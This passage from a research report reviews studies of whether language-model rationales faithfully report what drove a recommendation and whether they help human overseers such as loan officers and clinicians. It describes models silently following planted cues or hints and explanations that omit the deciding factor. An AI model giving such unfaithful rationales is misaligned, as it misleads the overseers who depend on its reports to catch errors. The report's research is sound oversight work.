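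The second formula accounts for there being less room to improve when predictions are already good. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made predictions perfect, and a negative score would mean that they made predictions worse.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement. Even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of that improvement unrealised. Some of it was impossible to achieve because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have scored 77.8 per cent, compared with its actual score of 35.6 per cent.

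The results also varied by subject, from an average of 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. The observers were language models, so the scores measure how much information the explanations contain, and a loan officer might extract more or less of it.

### Informative on average, silent on the deciding factor

Explanations can score well on average even when some are seriously misleading. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the larger models and in up to 15 per cent for the smallest.

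In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle, it should have gone straight again, because the principle did not depend on the victims' sex.

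An omission like this may not lower the overall score much. Suppose the bank runs the same test on its loan model with 100 pairs of applications. The model's recommendations depend mostly on debt, but in four pairs a sentence about religion changes the recommendation. Every rationale cites debt without mentioning religion. Observers predict 70 recommendations correctly without the rationales and 82 with them, a normalised gain of 12 ÷ 30, or 40 per cent. That is higher than any model scored in the study, even though the rationales omit the decisive factor in all four pairs. If no two paired applications differed in religion, the omission would not affect the score.

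The bank could look for this by checking which details changed in the pairs with misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues did so for the income data and found that misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed. Changes in race, sex or age made no difference. They infer that the explanations mostly mislead because models describe poorly how they weigh relevant factors, not because they hide bias. That is reassuring about the typical failure, but such averages could miss a rare one, like the religion case that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

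### Right answers and wrong answers

An approver would most like to know whether rationales are less faithful when the recommendation is wrong. The main tests don't compare rationales for right and wrong answers. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the 69.7 per cent describes rationales for mistakes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one reasoning step and deletes everything after it, but uses only questions that the model answered correctly. This restriction is meant to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task, but it also excludes the mistakes an approver is there to catch.

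Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. On this evidence, a model that reaches a sound recommendation because of a hint is very unlikely to mention the hint. However, the study tested only one model on puzzles, and in the experiments with planted wrong answers, the same model failed to mention far more than 5 per cent of the hints.

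In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) compared explanations of right and wrong answers on a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1 sorted film reviews, news articles and encyclopaedia entries into categories and explained each choice. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same kind of text, identified which words supported a category and which counted against it. Explanations of right answers mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than explanations of wrong answers did.

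Patil takes this as a sign that the explanations track evidence in the text and are not purely after-the-fact stories. But the pattern could show little more than that the model's explanations support whatever label it gave. By Patil's description, a word counts as supporting or contradicting relative to the category that the simple classifier assigned. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a review negative and DeepSeek-R1 labels it positive. Words of praise will then count as contradicting evidence, and DeepSeek-R1's explanation will naturally quote them to support its positive label. Patil also notes that overlap with another classifier's evidence isn't a direct measure of faithfulness.

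### Disputes over the tests

Mayne and colleagues object that planted-cue tests stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores the cue provides nothing to measure. This may be true of the strongest closed models, but not yet of models generally. In Young's experiment, the cues changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues object to any test that changes the input and watches the output. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer proves little. Removing a comma can also change an answer, so it is hard to tell whether the detail being tested caused the change. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

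Patil's own check illustrates the last two problems. DeepSeek-R1 categorised news articles correctly 84.75 per cent of the time when he removed the words that best supported the category, and 85.37 per cent of the time when he removed words at random. Removing the supposedly important words made hardly any more difference than removing random ones, which would have been easy to overlook without the random comparison.

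Researchers can address much of this criticism by repeating each run, including random changes as a control, and using natural cases. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of random variation for two models, took their comparison cases from real data, and got similar results with different prompts. The objection about ignored input partly supports the tests, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. If a rationale attributes the answer to certain words but removing them doesn't change the answer, the rationale was wrong about those words.

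They also want researchers to judge whether an explanation helps someone make a sound decision, which they call *actionability*. They say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also recommend treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. Treating them as arguments suits the loan officer better, because he can check an argument even if it is unfaithful.

Wang's objection, from May 2026, concerns language models that explain human decisions, but it also applies to rationales for AI recommendations. An account can help predict a decision without identifying what produced it. Anyone who claims more should specify what the account is supposed to capture and show that a system that merely invents good reasons would do worse. For a loan model, "the rationale is faithful" could mean that it names the factors that mattered, ranks them correctly, or gives the cut-off,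 and each claim needs its own test. The comparison with explanations written by other models was a step toward such testing, and most of the predictive benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. By Wang's standard, the evidence supports the claim that rationales help predict what models do, but only modestly supports the claim that they report what happened inside the model.

### The newest models

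The planted-cue results from August 2026 include large open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The five largest models all silently followed preferences more often when the preference came through a tool, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Gema and colleagues found that more reasoning effort reduced silent following in OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models but had no detectable effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce it.

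Evidence on closed models is older. In the simulatability test, explanations were highly misleading in 7.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning was faithful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna appears in this research only as a judge and monitor of other models. A bank that adopts a newer closed model can't assume that these rates still apply, and would have to run the tests on the kind of file it handles.

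### One "decline" on the screen

Suppose a bank tests its model and tells a loan officer that the model's rationales mention 70 per cent of the cues that change its recommendations. The officer then sees a recommendation to decline a loan, with three sentences about the applicant's debt, job and savings and no mention of anything improper. He has to judge how likely it is that something improper changed the recommendation.

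The share of rationales that conceal a cue, among those that mention none, depends on how often such cues decide the bank's recommendations. The planted-cue test can't measure this, because the researchers chose how many cues to plant. If cues decide 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, the rationales will mention the cue in 70 cases and omit it in 30. The other 900 have no cue to mention, so 30 of the 930 rationales that mention no cue conceal one, or about 3 per cent. If cues decide 400 of every 1,000, then 120 of the 720 rationales that mention no cue conceal one, or about 17 per cent.

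A simulatability score is no easier to apply to a single case. A normalised gain of 30 per cent means that, over many cases, rationales from this model closed 30 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. It isn't the chance that a particular rationale is faithful, or the share of it that is true. The score can help the bank choose between models, but not the officer who has to choose between two applicants. A model's stated confidence might help with individual cases, since Mayne and colleagues found in early experiments that more confident answers tended to come with more informative explanations.

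The officer would learn more by experimenting with the application itself. He could change the debt ratio from 43 to 30 per cent, leave everything else as it is, and run the model several times. If it still recommends "decline", the ratio was not decisive, even if it appears in the rationale as the reason. If it switches to approval, the ratio mattered, though something else in the file may have mattered too.

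## Telling better approvals from more frequent ones

A bank could run all of these faithfulness tests without involving a loan officer. To find out whether rationales improve approvals, researchers have to give people both right and wrong recommendations and record which ones they approve.

Few researchers test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the titles and abstracts in a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used phrases that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had run one. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss experiments described in other words. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. They also cite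 an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested their methods with users.

Many of the tests they did find were weak. Some researchers just asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they thought the output was explainable, which measures only how plausible a rationale is.

### Confidence rose but accuracy didn't

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and accuracy separately. They gave 27 master's students puzzles from the RAVEN collection, in which the solver picks one of eight panels to complete a grid of shapes. Each student answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. The researchers paid the students for each right answer and told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the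 time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they would have credited the explanation with an improvement and missed the gain in accuracy from the AI's answer.

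Cohen and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped when the AI was wrong, which is when an approver most needs help. In those cases, the students were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8 to 62.0 per cent. With 27 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The explanations were also a mixture of text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced a different model. Since everyone saw the explanation last, a third look at the puzzle may also have added to their confidence.

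### Accuracy depends on how often the AI is right

In a second RAVEN experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave each of the eight options. Every student attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them.

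The researchers measured how often students gave the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they recovered when it was wrong. *Error recovery* is the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, then

accuracy = *p* × agreement with right advice + (1 − *p*) × error recovery

For the group with written explanations, this gives 0.60 × 84.2 + 0.40 × 16.2 = 57.0 per cent. The same two rates can be put into the formula with a more accurate AI:

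| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right advice | Error recovery | Accuracy if *p* = 0.60 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 80.8% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 73.9% |

Students shown probabilities score higher when the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, and students shown explanations score higher when it is right 95 per cent of the time. The order changes at about 72 per cent. The students' behaviour is the same in the last two columns. When the AI is seldom wrong, correcting its errors adds little to the total score, so a design can score well even if students miss most of the errors. If the AI got 50 out of 1,000 puzzles wrong, the students with explanations would correct about 8 of those errors and those with probabilities about 19.

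The 95 per cent column is a projection. People who worked with a more accurate AI would probably accept its answers more often, so both rates would change.

The figures illustrate the formula better than they rank the two designs. The groups showed no statistically significant differences in agreement, error recovery or accuracy. They also saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, produced the ones with probabilities. The researchers picked puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60 per cent, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. On written logic problems, the same researchers found a clear advantage for explanations.

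Cohen and colleagues also counted an error as recovered only if the student then chose the right panel. Students working alone solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, so some of those with AI help may have spotted a wrong answer but been unable to find the right one. A loan officer who rejects a wrong "decline" doesn't have this problem, because the only alternative is to approve.

In this experiment, the trust ratings were in line with accuracy. Students rated their trust in the probabilities at 4.54 out of 5 and in the written explanations at 3.95, and the group with probabilities was also slightly more accurate, although neither difference was significant. Ratings don't always match performance, so a study has to measure performance to find out whether they do.

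### Discrimination and the approval threshold

The students given written explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers than those given probabilities, and corrected fewer of its wrong ones. Explanations would produce this pattern if they made people more willing to accept any answer. To separate this willingness from the ability to spot errors, researchers use signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI systems.

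In this approach, an approver feels some amount of doubt about each recommendation. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but some right recommendations raise more doubt than some wrong ones. The approver rejects a recommendation when his doubt passes the *approval threshold*. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how much higher the average doubt is for wrong recommendations than for right ones, measured in standard deviations.

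Researchers can't observe doubt directly, but they can estimate both quantities from the rejections by assuming that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

- d′ = *z*(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − *z*(share of right recommendations rejected)
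- threshold = −½ × [*z*(share of wrong recommendations rejected) + *z*(share of right recommendations rejected)]

The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and a higher value means the approver needs more doubt before rejecting. Someone who rejects 30 per cent of both kinds has a d′ of zero, as does someone who rejects 5 per cent of both.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. On the recommendation-only screen, he rejects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. *z*(40%) is −0.25 and *z*(20%) is −0.84, so his d′ is 0.59. The bank then adds rationales, which might reassure him or might give him some insight into the cases:

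| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ | Threshold | Accuracy | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 76.0% | 60 |
| Rationale reassures | 25% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.98 | 83.5% | 75 |
| Rationale gives insight | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 87.0% | 40 |

If the rationales reassure him, his accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points, but he approves 15 more wrong recommendations and is barely better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Given one of each at random, he would feel more doubt about the wrong one about 66 per cent of the time when he sees only the recommendations, and 67 per cent of the time with reassuring rationales. With rationales that give insight, he would do so 86 per cent of the time. His threshold for approval would stay about the same, and he would approve fewer wrong recommendations and reject fewer right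 ones.

Reassurance can be good for the bank. The officer was rejecting 180 right recommendations from a system that is right nine times out of ten. The reassuring rationales halve that number but lead him to approve 15 more wrong recommendations, which is worth it unless a wrong approval costs the bank more than six times as much as a wrong rejection. But the bank might get the same result by telling him how accurate the system is. If the bank wanted only accuracy, it could tell him to approve everything. He would then be right 90 per cent of the time but catch no errors.

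### How well people and models discriminate

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, about matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk that an offender would be arrested again. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They were also too reluctant to switch, given that the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases.

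Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 variations and over 50,000 further decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of explanations improving people's discrimination or making them readier to accept advice. Most of these explanations highlighted words or showed similar examples, so the result is limited evidence about written reasons. Dermatologists did receive some text, along with marked-up images, and were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis.

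Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested for changes in the threshold. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions.

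AI recommendations led people to say that a theme was present on less evidence. Their threshold for evidence was 0.19 lower with a recommendation than with no help, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and their threshold didn't change significantly. Participants who knew more about the subject were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their threshold was no different.

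Benk and Miller measured the threshold for finding a theme, which isn't quite the threshold for approving a recommendation. Someone who needs less evidence to see a theme will also be more likely to reject a recommendation that says there isn't one. They don't report testing whether the explanation lowered the threshold further than the recommendation alone. Still, their experiment shows how people's standards can change while their overall accuracy stays the same.

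A rationale can also make an overseer more suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five language models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The recommendations came with no account of how the assistant had reached them, a short account, or a long one in which the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement. The evidence stayed the same and always included the review that exposed the error.

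The models rejected at least 99 per cent of the wrong recommendations with or without an account. But as the accounts grew longer, some models also rejected more of the right recommendations. The worst affected model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the right recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent, while two models from Anthropic hardly changed. This happened partly because the models failed to match reviews to the restaurants they described. Adding labels reduced the wrong rejections but didn't eliminate them.

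People may react quite differently, and they catch fewer than 99 per cent of errors. But the experiment shows that error recovery isn't enough as a measure, because on that figure alone the longest rationales would have looked harmless or even slightly helpful.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

When an officer forms his own view of an application first and the AI then disagrees, he has to decide whose view to follow. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define his *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which he follows the AI. Counting only disagreements leaves out the cases he would have decided the same way without help. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

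Suppose the officer and the AI each assess 100 applications. They agree on 60 and are right about 54 of those. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right about 25 and the officer about 15. The calculation needs four totals:

- Always following the AI would give 54 + 25 = 79 right decisions, and always following the officer would give 69. The better of these, 79, is the *rational baseline*.
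- If the files contain enough to show who is right each time, an ideal decision-maker would get 54 + 40 = 94. This is the *rational benchmark*.
- The officer actually follows the AI 28 times, and it is right in 20 of them. He keeps his own view 12 times and is right in 7. His total is 54 + 20 + 7 = 81.
- An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 28 times would get 54 + 25 + 12 = 91.

The officer falls 13 right decisions short of the benchmark. He loses three because he follows the AI more often than the ideal 25 times (*reliance loss*), and ten because he picks the wrong cases to follow it in (*discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 15 here, so the reliance loss is 20 per cent and the discrimination loss 67 per cent. Persuading this officer to trust the AI a little less would gain the bank at most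 three right decisions.

By their definition, he over-relies on the AI because 28 is more than 25. The more common definition of over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation. They object that this judges a decision by how it turned out. If the officer had good grounds to think a recommendation was 95 per cent likely to be right, approving it was sensible even if it turned out to be wrong. This is a fair way to judge the officer, but the bank still needs to know how many wrong recommendations he approved, because applicants bear the consequences even when his choice was sensible.

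Guo and colleagues used their method to re-examine a 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI answers to law school admission questions. Explanations did not measurably improve people's performance, and Bansal's team suspected that people who saw them relied on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind of loss.

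The size of that loss depends on how good the ideal decision-maker is. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues trained and scored the ideal decision-maker on the same data, which exaggerates how well anyone could have done. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

Some experiments leave hardly any room for human judgement to help. Guo and colleagues also re-examined a study of fake hotel reviews in which, by Berger and colleagues' figures, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people working alone 51 per cent. Even an ideal combination of human and AI judgements would have been only slightly better than always accepting the AI's answer. Always accepting it also beat the average performance of every group, with or without explanations, so an explanation that made people accept everything would have produced better results than any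 group achieved on average.

Guo and colleagues point out in a footnote that an explanation cannot help their ideal decision-maker, because it is derived from the case and the recommendation. The ideal decision-maker already has both and knows how often the AI is right in such cases. A loan officer has the same file but may not have read all of it or know every lending rule, so a rationale can still help him. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between a sign of trouble being available to an overseer and the overseer noticing it.

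Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of only describing how it decides. An experiment with 110 people supports the idea, though it used confidence scores instead of written reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which is unrelated to the restaurant recommendation paper with the same main title, kept the AI's accuracy at 66 per cent and varied how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. After seeing the AI's advice, participants were right 67 per cent of the time when its confidence did not separate them at all, and 78 per cent when it separated them almost perfectly. Few real systems have confidence scores that good. As Cohen and colleagues note, a model can be confident and wrong, and an approver then needs other evidence to find the error.

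## Experiments that add a written rationale to a recommendation

Most experiments that compare explanations with a recommendation-only condition have used highlighted words, heatmaps or examples of similar cases. Language models have made it easy to test a few sentences of argument, which is what the loan officer sees.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds ventures tackling social problems, received over 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges. Staff reject about half of all applications at a first screening, and outside judges assess the rest. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals in the health challenge and had 228 people screen them, producing 3,002 decisions to pass or reject.

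A proposal must meet five criteria. Three are largely factual: it has at least a prototype, addresses the challenge's question, and uses technology. The other two require judgement: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed every proposal on each criterion, guided by examples from the previous year's screening. It wrote out its reasoning, produced a rationale of around 200 words, and gave a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. The researchers treated a score below 75 per cent as a failure. They chose that cut-off because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals, and they concede it is somewhat arbitrary. At this cut-off, the AI recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 proposals.

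Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, the recommendation only, or the recommendation with its rationale. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each one. Reading a 200-word rationale takes most people more than half a minute, which left little time to check it. Screeners with rationales took no longer to decide than the others, although they had more to read.

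The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. In the "no AI" column, the screeners had not seen the recommendation.

| The AI recommended | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Rejecting it on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Rejecting it on a criterion of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

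Seeing the recommendation raised agreement in every row. Adding the rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where agreement rose by about 12 percentage points. Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and non-experts. Across all proposals, agreement was 73 per cent with the recommendation alone and 75 per cent with the rationale, so the overall figures barely show the effect in the last row.

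The last row also had the most disagreement between people and the AI. Without AI advice, screeners passed 76 per cent of the proposals that the AI rejected on a criterion of judgement. In interviews, screeners said they tend to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when there is no clear objective reason to reject it. A rationale gave them a reason to reject the proposal, but that reason was not necessarily sound.

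### Three versions of the findings

To judge whether the rationales helped, the researchers also needed a standard for which proposals deserved to pass. Their standard and conclusions differ between versions of the paper. The table above comes from the 2024 working paper. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) presented the experiment again at a conference, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. For the 2026 version, this report relies on two secondary accounts. Wright (2026) quotes from it in a technology news article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and a post on Okoone's company blog, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, adds some details.

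| Version | Where rationales raised agreement | Quality of decisions | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rejections on criteria of judgement | People with the recommendation only chose better proposals than either other group | A rationale reduces the need to examine the proposal |
| 2025 | Overall; AI advice of both kinds had most influence on rejections | Both AI groups did better than people without AI; rationales added no improvement | People take a persuasive, consistent story as a sign of a sound recommendation |
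| 2026 | Mainly rejections, including wrong ones | The recommendation alone improved decisions; with rationales there was no improvement | Persuasive text takes the place of independent checking |

All three versions report that rationales made people follow the AI more, and none reports that they improved decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. They differ on whether rationales added nothing or cancelled out the benefit of the recommendation.

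Successive versions also became more definite about screeners rejecting good proposals. In a supplementary analysis, the 2024 paper found that people given rationales chose lower-quality proposals than people given only the recommendation. The 2025 abstract says rationales may have increased the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential. According to Wright, the 2026 version reports a substantial increase in false negatives, meaning proposals that the screener rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced.

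Part of the disagreement may come from the difference in standards. In 2024 the researchers used outside judges' ratings of several aspects of quality. In 2026 they used an expert panel's view of which proposals should advance, and the panel had four members, according to Okoone. Neither standard is definitive, since a venture that four experts would turn down might still succeed. The AI also rejected only 28 proposals, so any finding about its wrong rejections rests on some fraction of those 28, however many people screened each one. If the panel had judged a few of them differently, the result could have changed.

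Okoone adds that rationales reduced the opposite error, in which screeners pass proposals that the panel would have rejected. If so, the rationales seem to have made screeners more likely to reject proposals, rather than better at telling good ones from bad. That could still be a problem for MIT Solve, because its outside judges can turn down a weak proposal that passes screening but never see a strong one that screeners reject.

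Of the 228 participants, 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates, and the other 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. Wright's description of them as experienced evaluators is therefore inaccurate. This doesn't undermine the result, since experts and non-experts responded similarly in the 2024 analysis, but most of the evidence comes from people new to the job.

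### What mouse clicks can show

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. Among people shown rationales, those who clicked more were more likely to override the AI when it rejected a proposal on a factual criterion. The researchers estimated that making about 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with 33 per cent higher odds of passing the proposal. They interpreted this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

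When the AI recommended rejection on a criterion that required judgement, more clicking was associated with more agreement among people who saw only the recommendation. The researchers suggest that these people had to search the proposal for whatever the AI might have objected to, while people who also saw a rationale could rely on it and decide sooner.

The clicks are weak evidence for the claim that rationales replace checking. People chose how much to click, so the clicking may not have caused the overrides. Lane and colleagues mention that someone who had already decided to override the AI might look through the application for a justification. The difference in clicks between the three conditions was also only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and a click doesn't show whether the person compared a claim with the application.

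According to Wright, the 2026 version makes the stronger claim that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. A higher rate of wrongly rejected applications would fit that description, but it could arise because people stopped checking or because they checked and found the argument convincing. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by planting a false statement in the rationale that the application plainly contradicts, then seeing who notices.

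### Prescriptions with a right answer

Exam questions have known correct answers, so the standard for judging decisions is certain. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescribing problems each, for 3,855 decisions in total. Each problem had five options, one of them correct. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers paid them under a scoring rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe.

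The AI was right 73.4 per cent of the time. On a separate set of similar questions, the students averaged 61.7 per cent without help.

In one problem, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70 per cent chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30 per cent. Its explanation compared his test results with the recommended levels, then described what each drug does well. A student could check the test results against the question, but deciding whether they made atorvastatin the better choice required the medical judgement that the question was testing.

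The researchers compared students who saw such explanations with students who saw only the advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. An undated draft about the same experiment, Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

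- 2025 version: 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points gained
- undated draft: 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9 points gained

The 2025 version reports an overall gain of 3.3 points, which matches the calculation. The draft reports 3.2, which doesn't follow from its own figures, so the 2025 figures look more reliable. In both versions, explanations help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong.

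Based on the 2025 figures, adding explanations to 1,000 recommendations would lead to about 46 more correct decisions where the AI was right and 13 fewer where it was wrong. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise the average accuracy of decisions whenever the AI was right more than 44 per cent of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). A hospital that measured only average accuracy would not notice that its doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

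Khanna and colleagues attribute the pattern to explanations being equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. Explanations led students to revise their beliefs by an extra 0.084 after wrong advice and only 0.030 after right advice, on the researchers' scale. Some of that difference may arise because students who already favoured the correct treatment had less room to revise their beliefs when the AI recommended it too. When the AI was wrong, explanations made students' answers worse but raised their confidence by 4.6 points.

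With explanations, students gave the AI's advice somewhat less weight when it was wrong than when it was right, but still more than its 73 per cent accuracy justified. The researchers calculated how accurate students would have to believe the AI was to revise their beliefs as they did. The figure was 88.2 per cent when the AI was right and 79.2 per cent when it was wrong.

When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered participants' accuracy by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities for its top two choices, compared with 3.1 points if it gave a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that a probability leaves people in some doubt, which the explanation then resolves. A confidence score may therefore not keep an approver cautious when it comes with an argument for the leading option.

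The loss was largest among competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves. With explanations, they gained only 3.6 points, and they lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Less competent, overconfident students gained 9.9 points. A hospital choosing someone to review AI recommendations would presumably prefer the first group.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident, or only to less competent users. They estimate that adapting explanations to competence would be worth $2.59 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion for showing them to everyone. They extrapolate from students answering exam questions to 500 million diagnoses a year, assuming each error costs $11,000. The comparison between policies is more informative than the dollar amounts, but it still needs testing with practising doctors. An exam question presents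 the entire case in a few lines, whereas a doctor who doubted an explanation could order another test or ask the patient.

### Earlier trials and a null result

The same pattern appeared before language models wrote the explanations. In their 2021 experiments on product review sentiment and the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis showed that this extra acceptance did little harm on the law questions.

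Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations of AI diagnoses on 457 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients, the researchers used an AI model that they had deliberately biased, for example by making it more likely to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, which could show that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

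| Change in accuracy from the clinicians' baseline of 73.0% | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations didn't make the biased model more harmful, but they didn't reliably expose the bias either. The difference of about two points in the bottom row was not statistically significant. A heatmap is also less of an argument than a paragraph of medical reasoning, which may be why explanations didn't cause the harm in this trial that Khanna and colleagues found.

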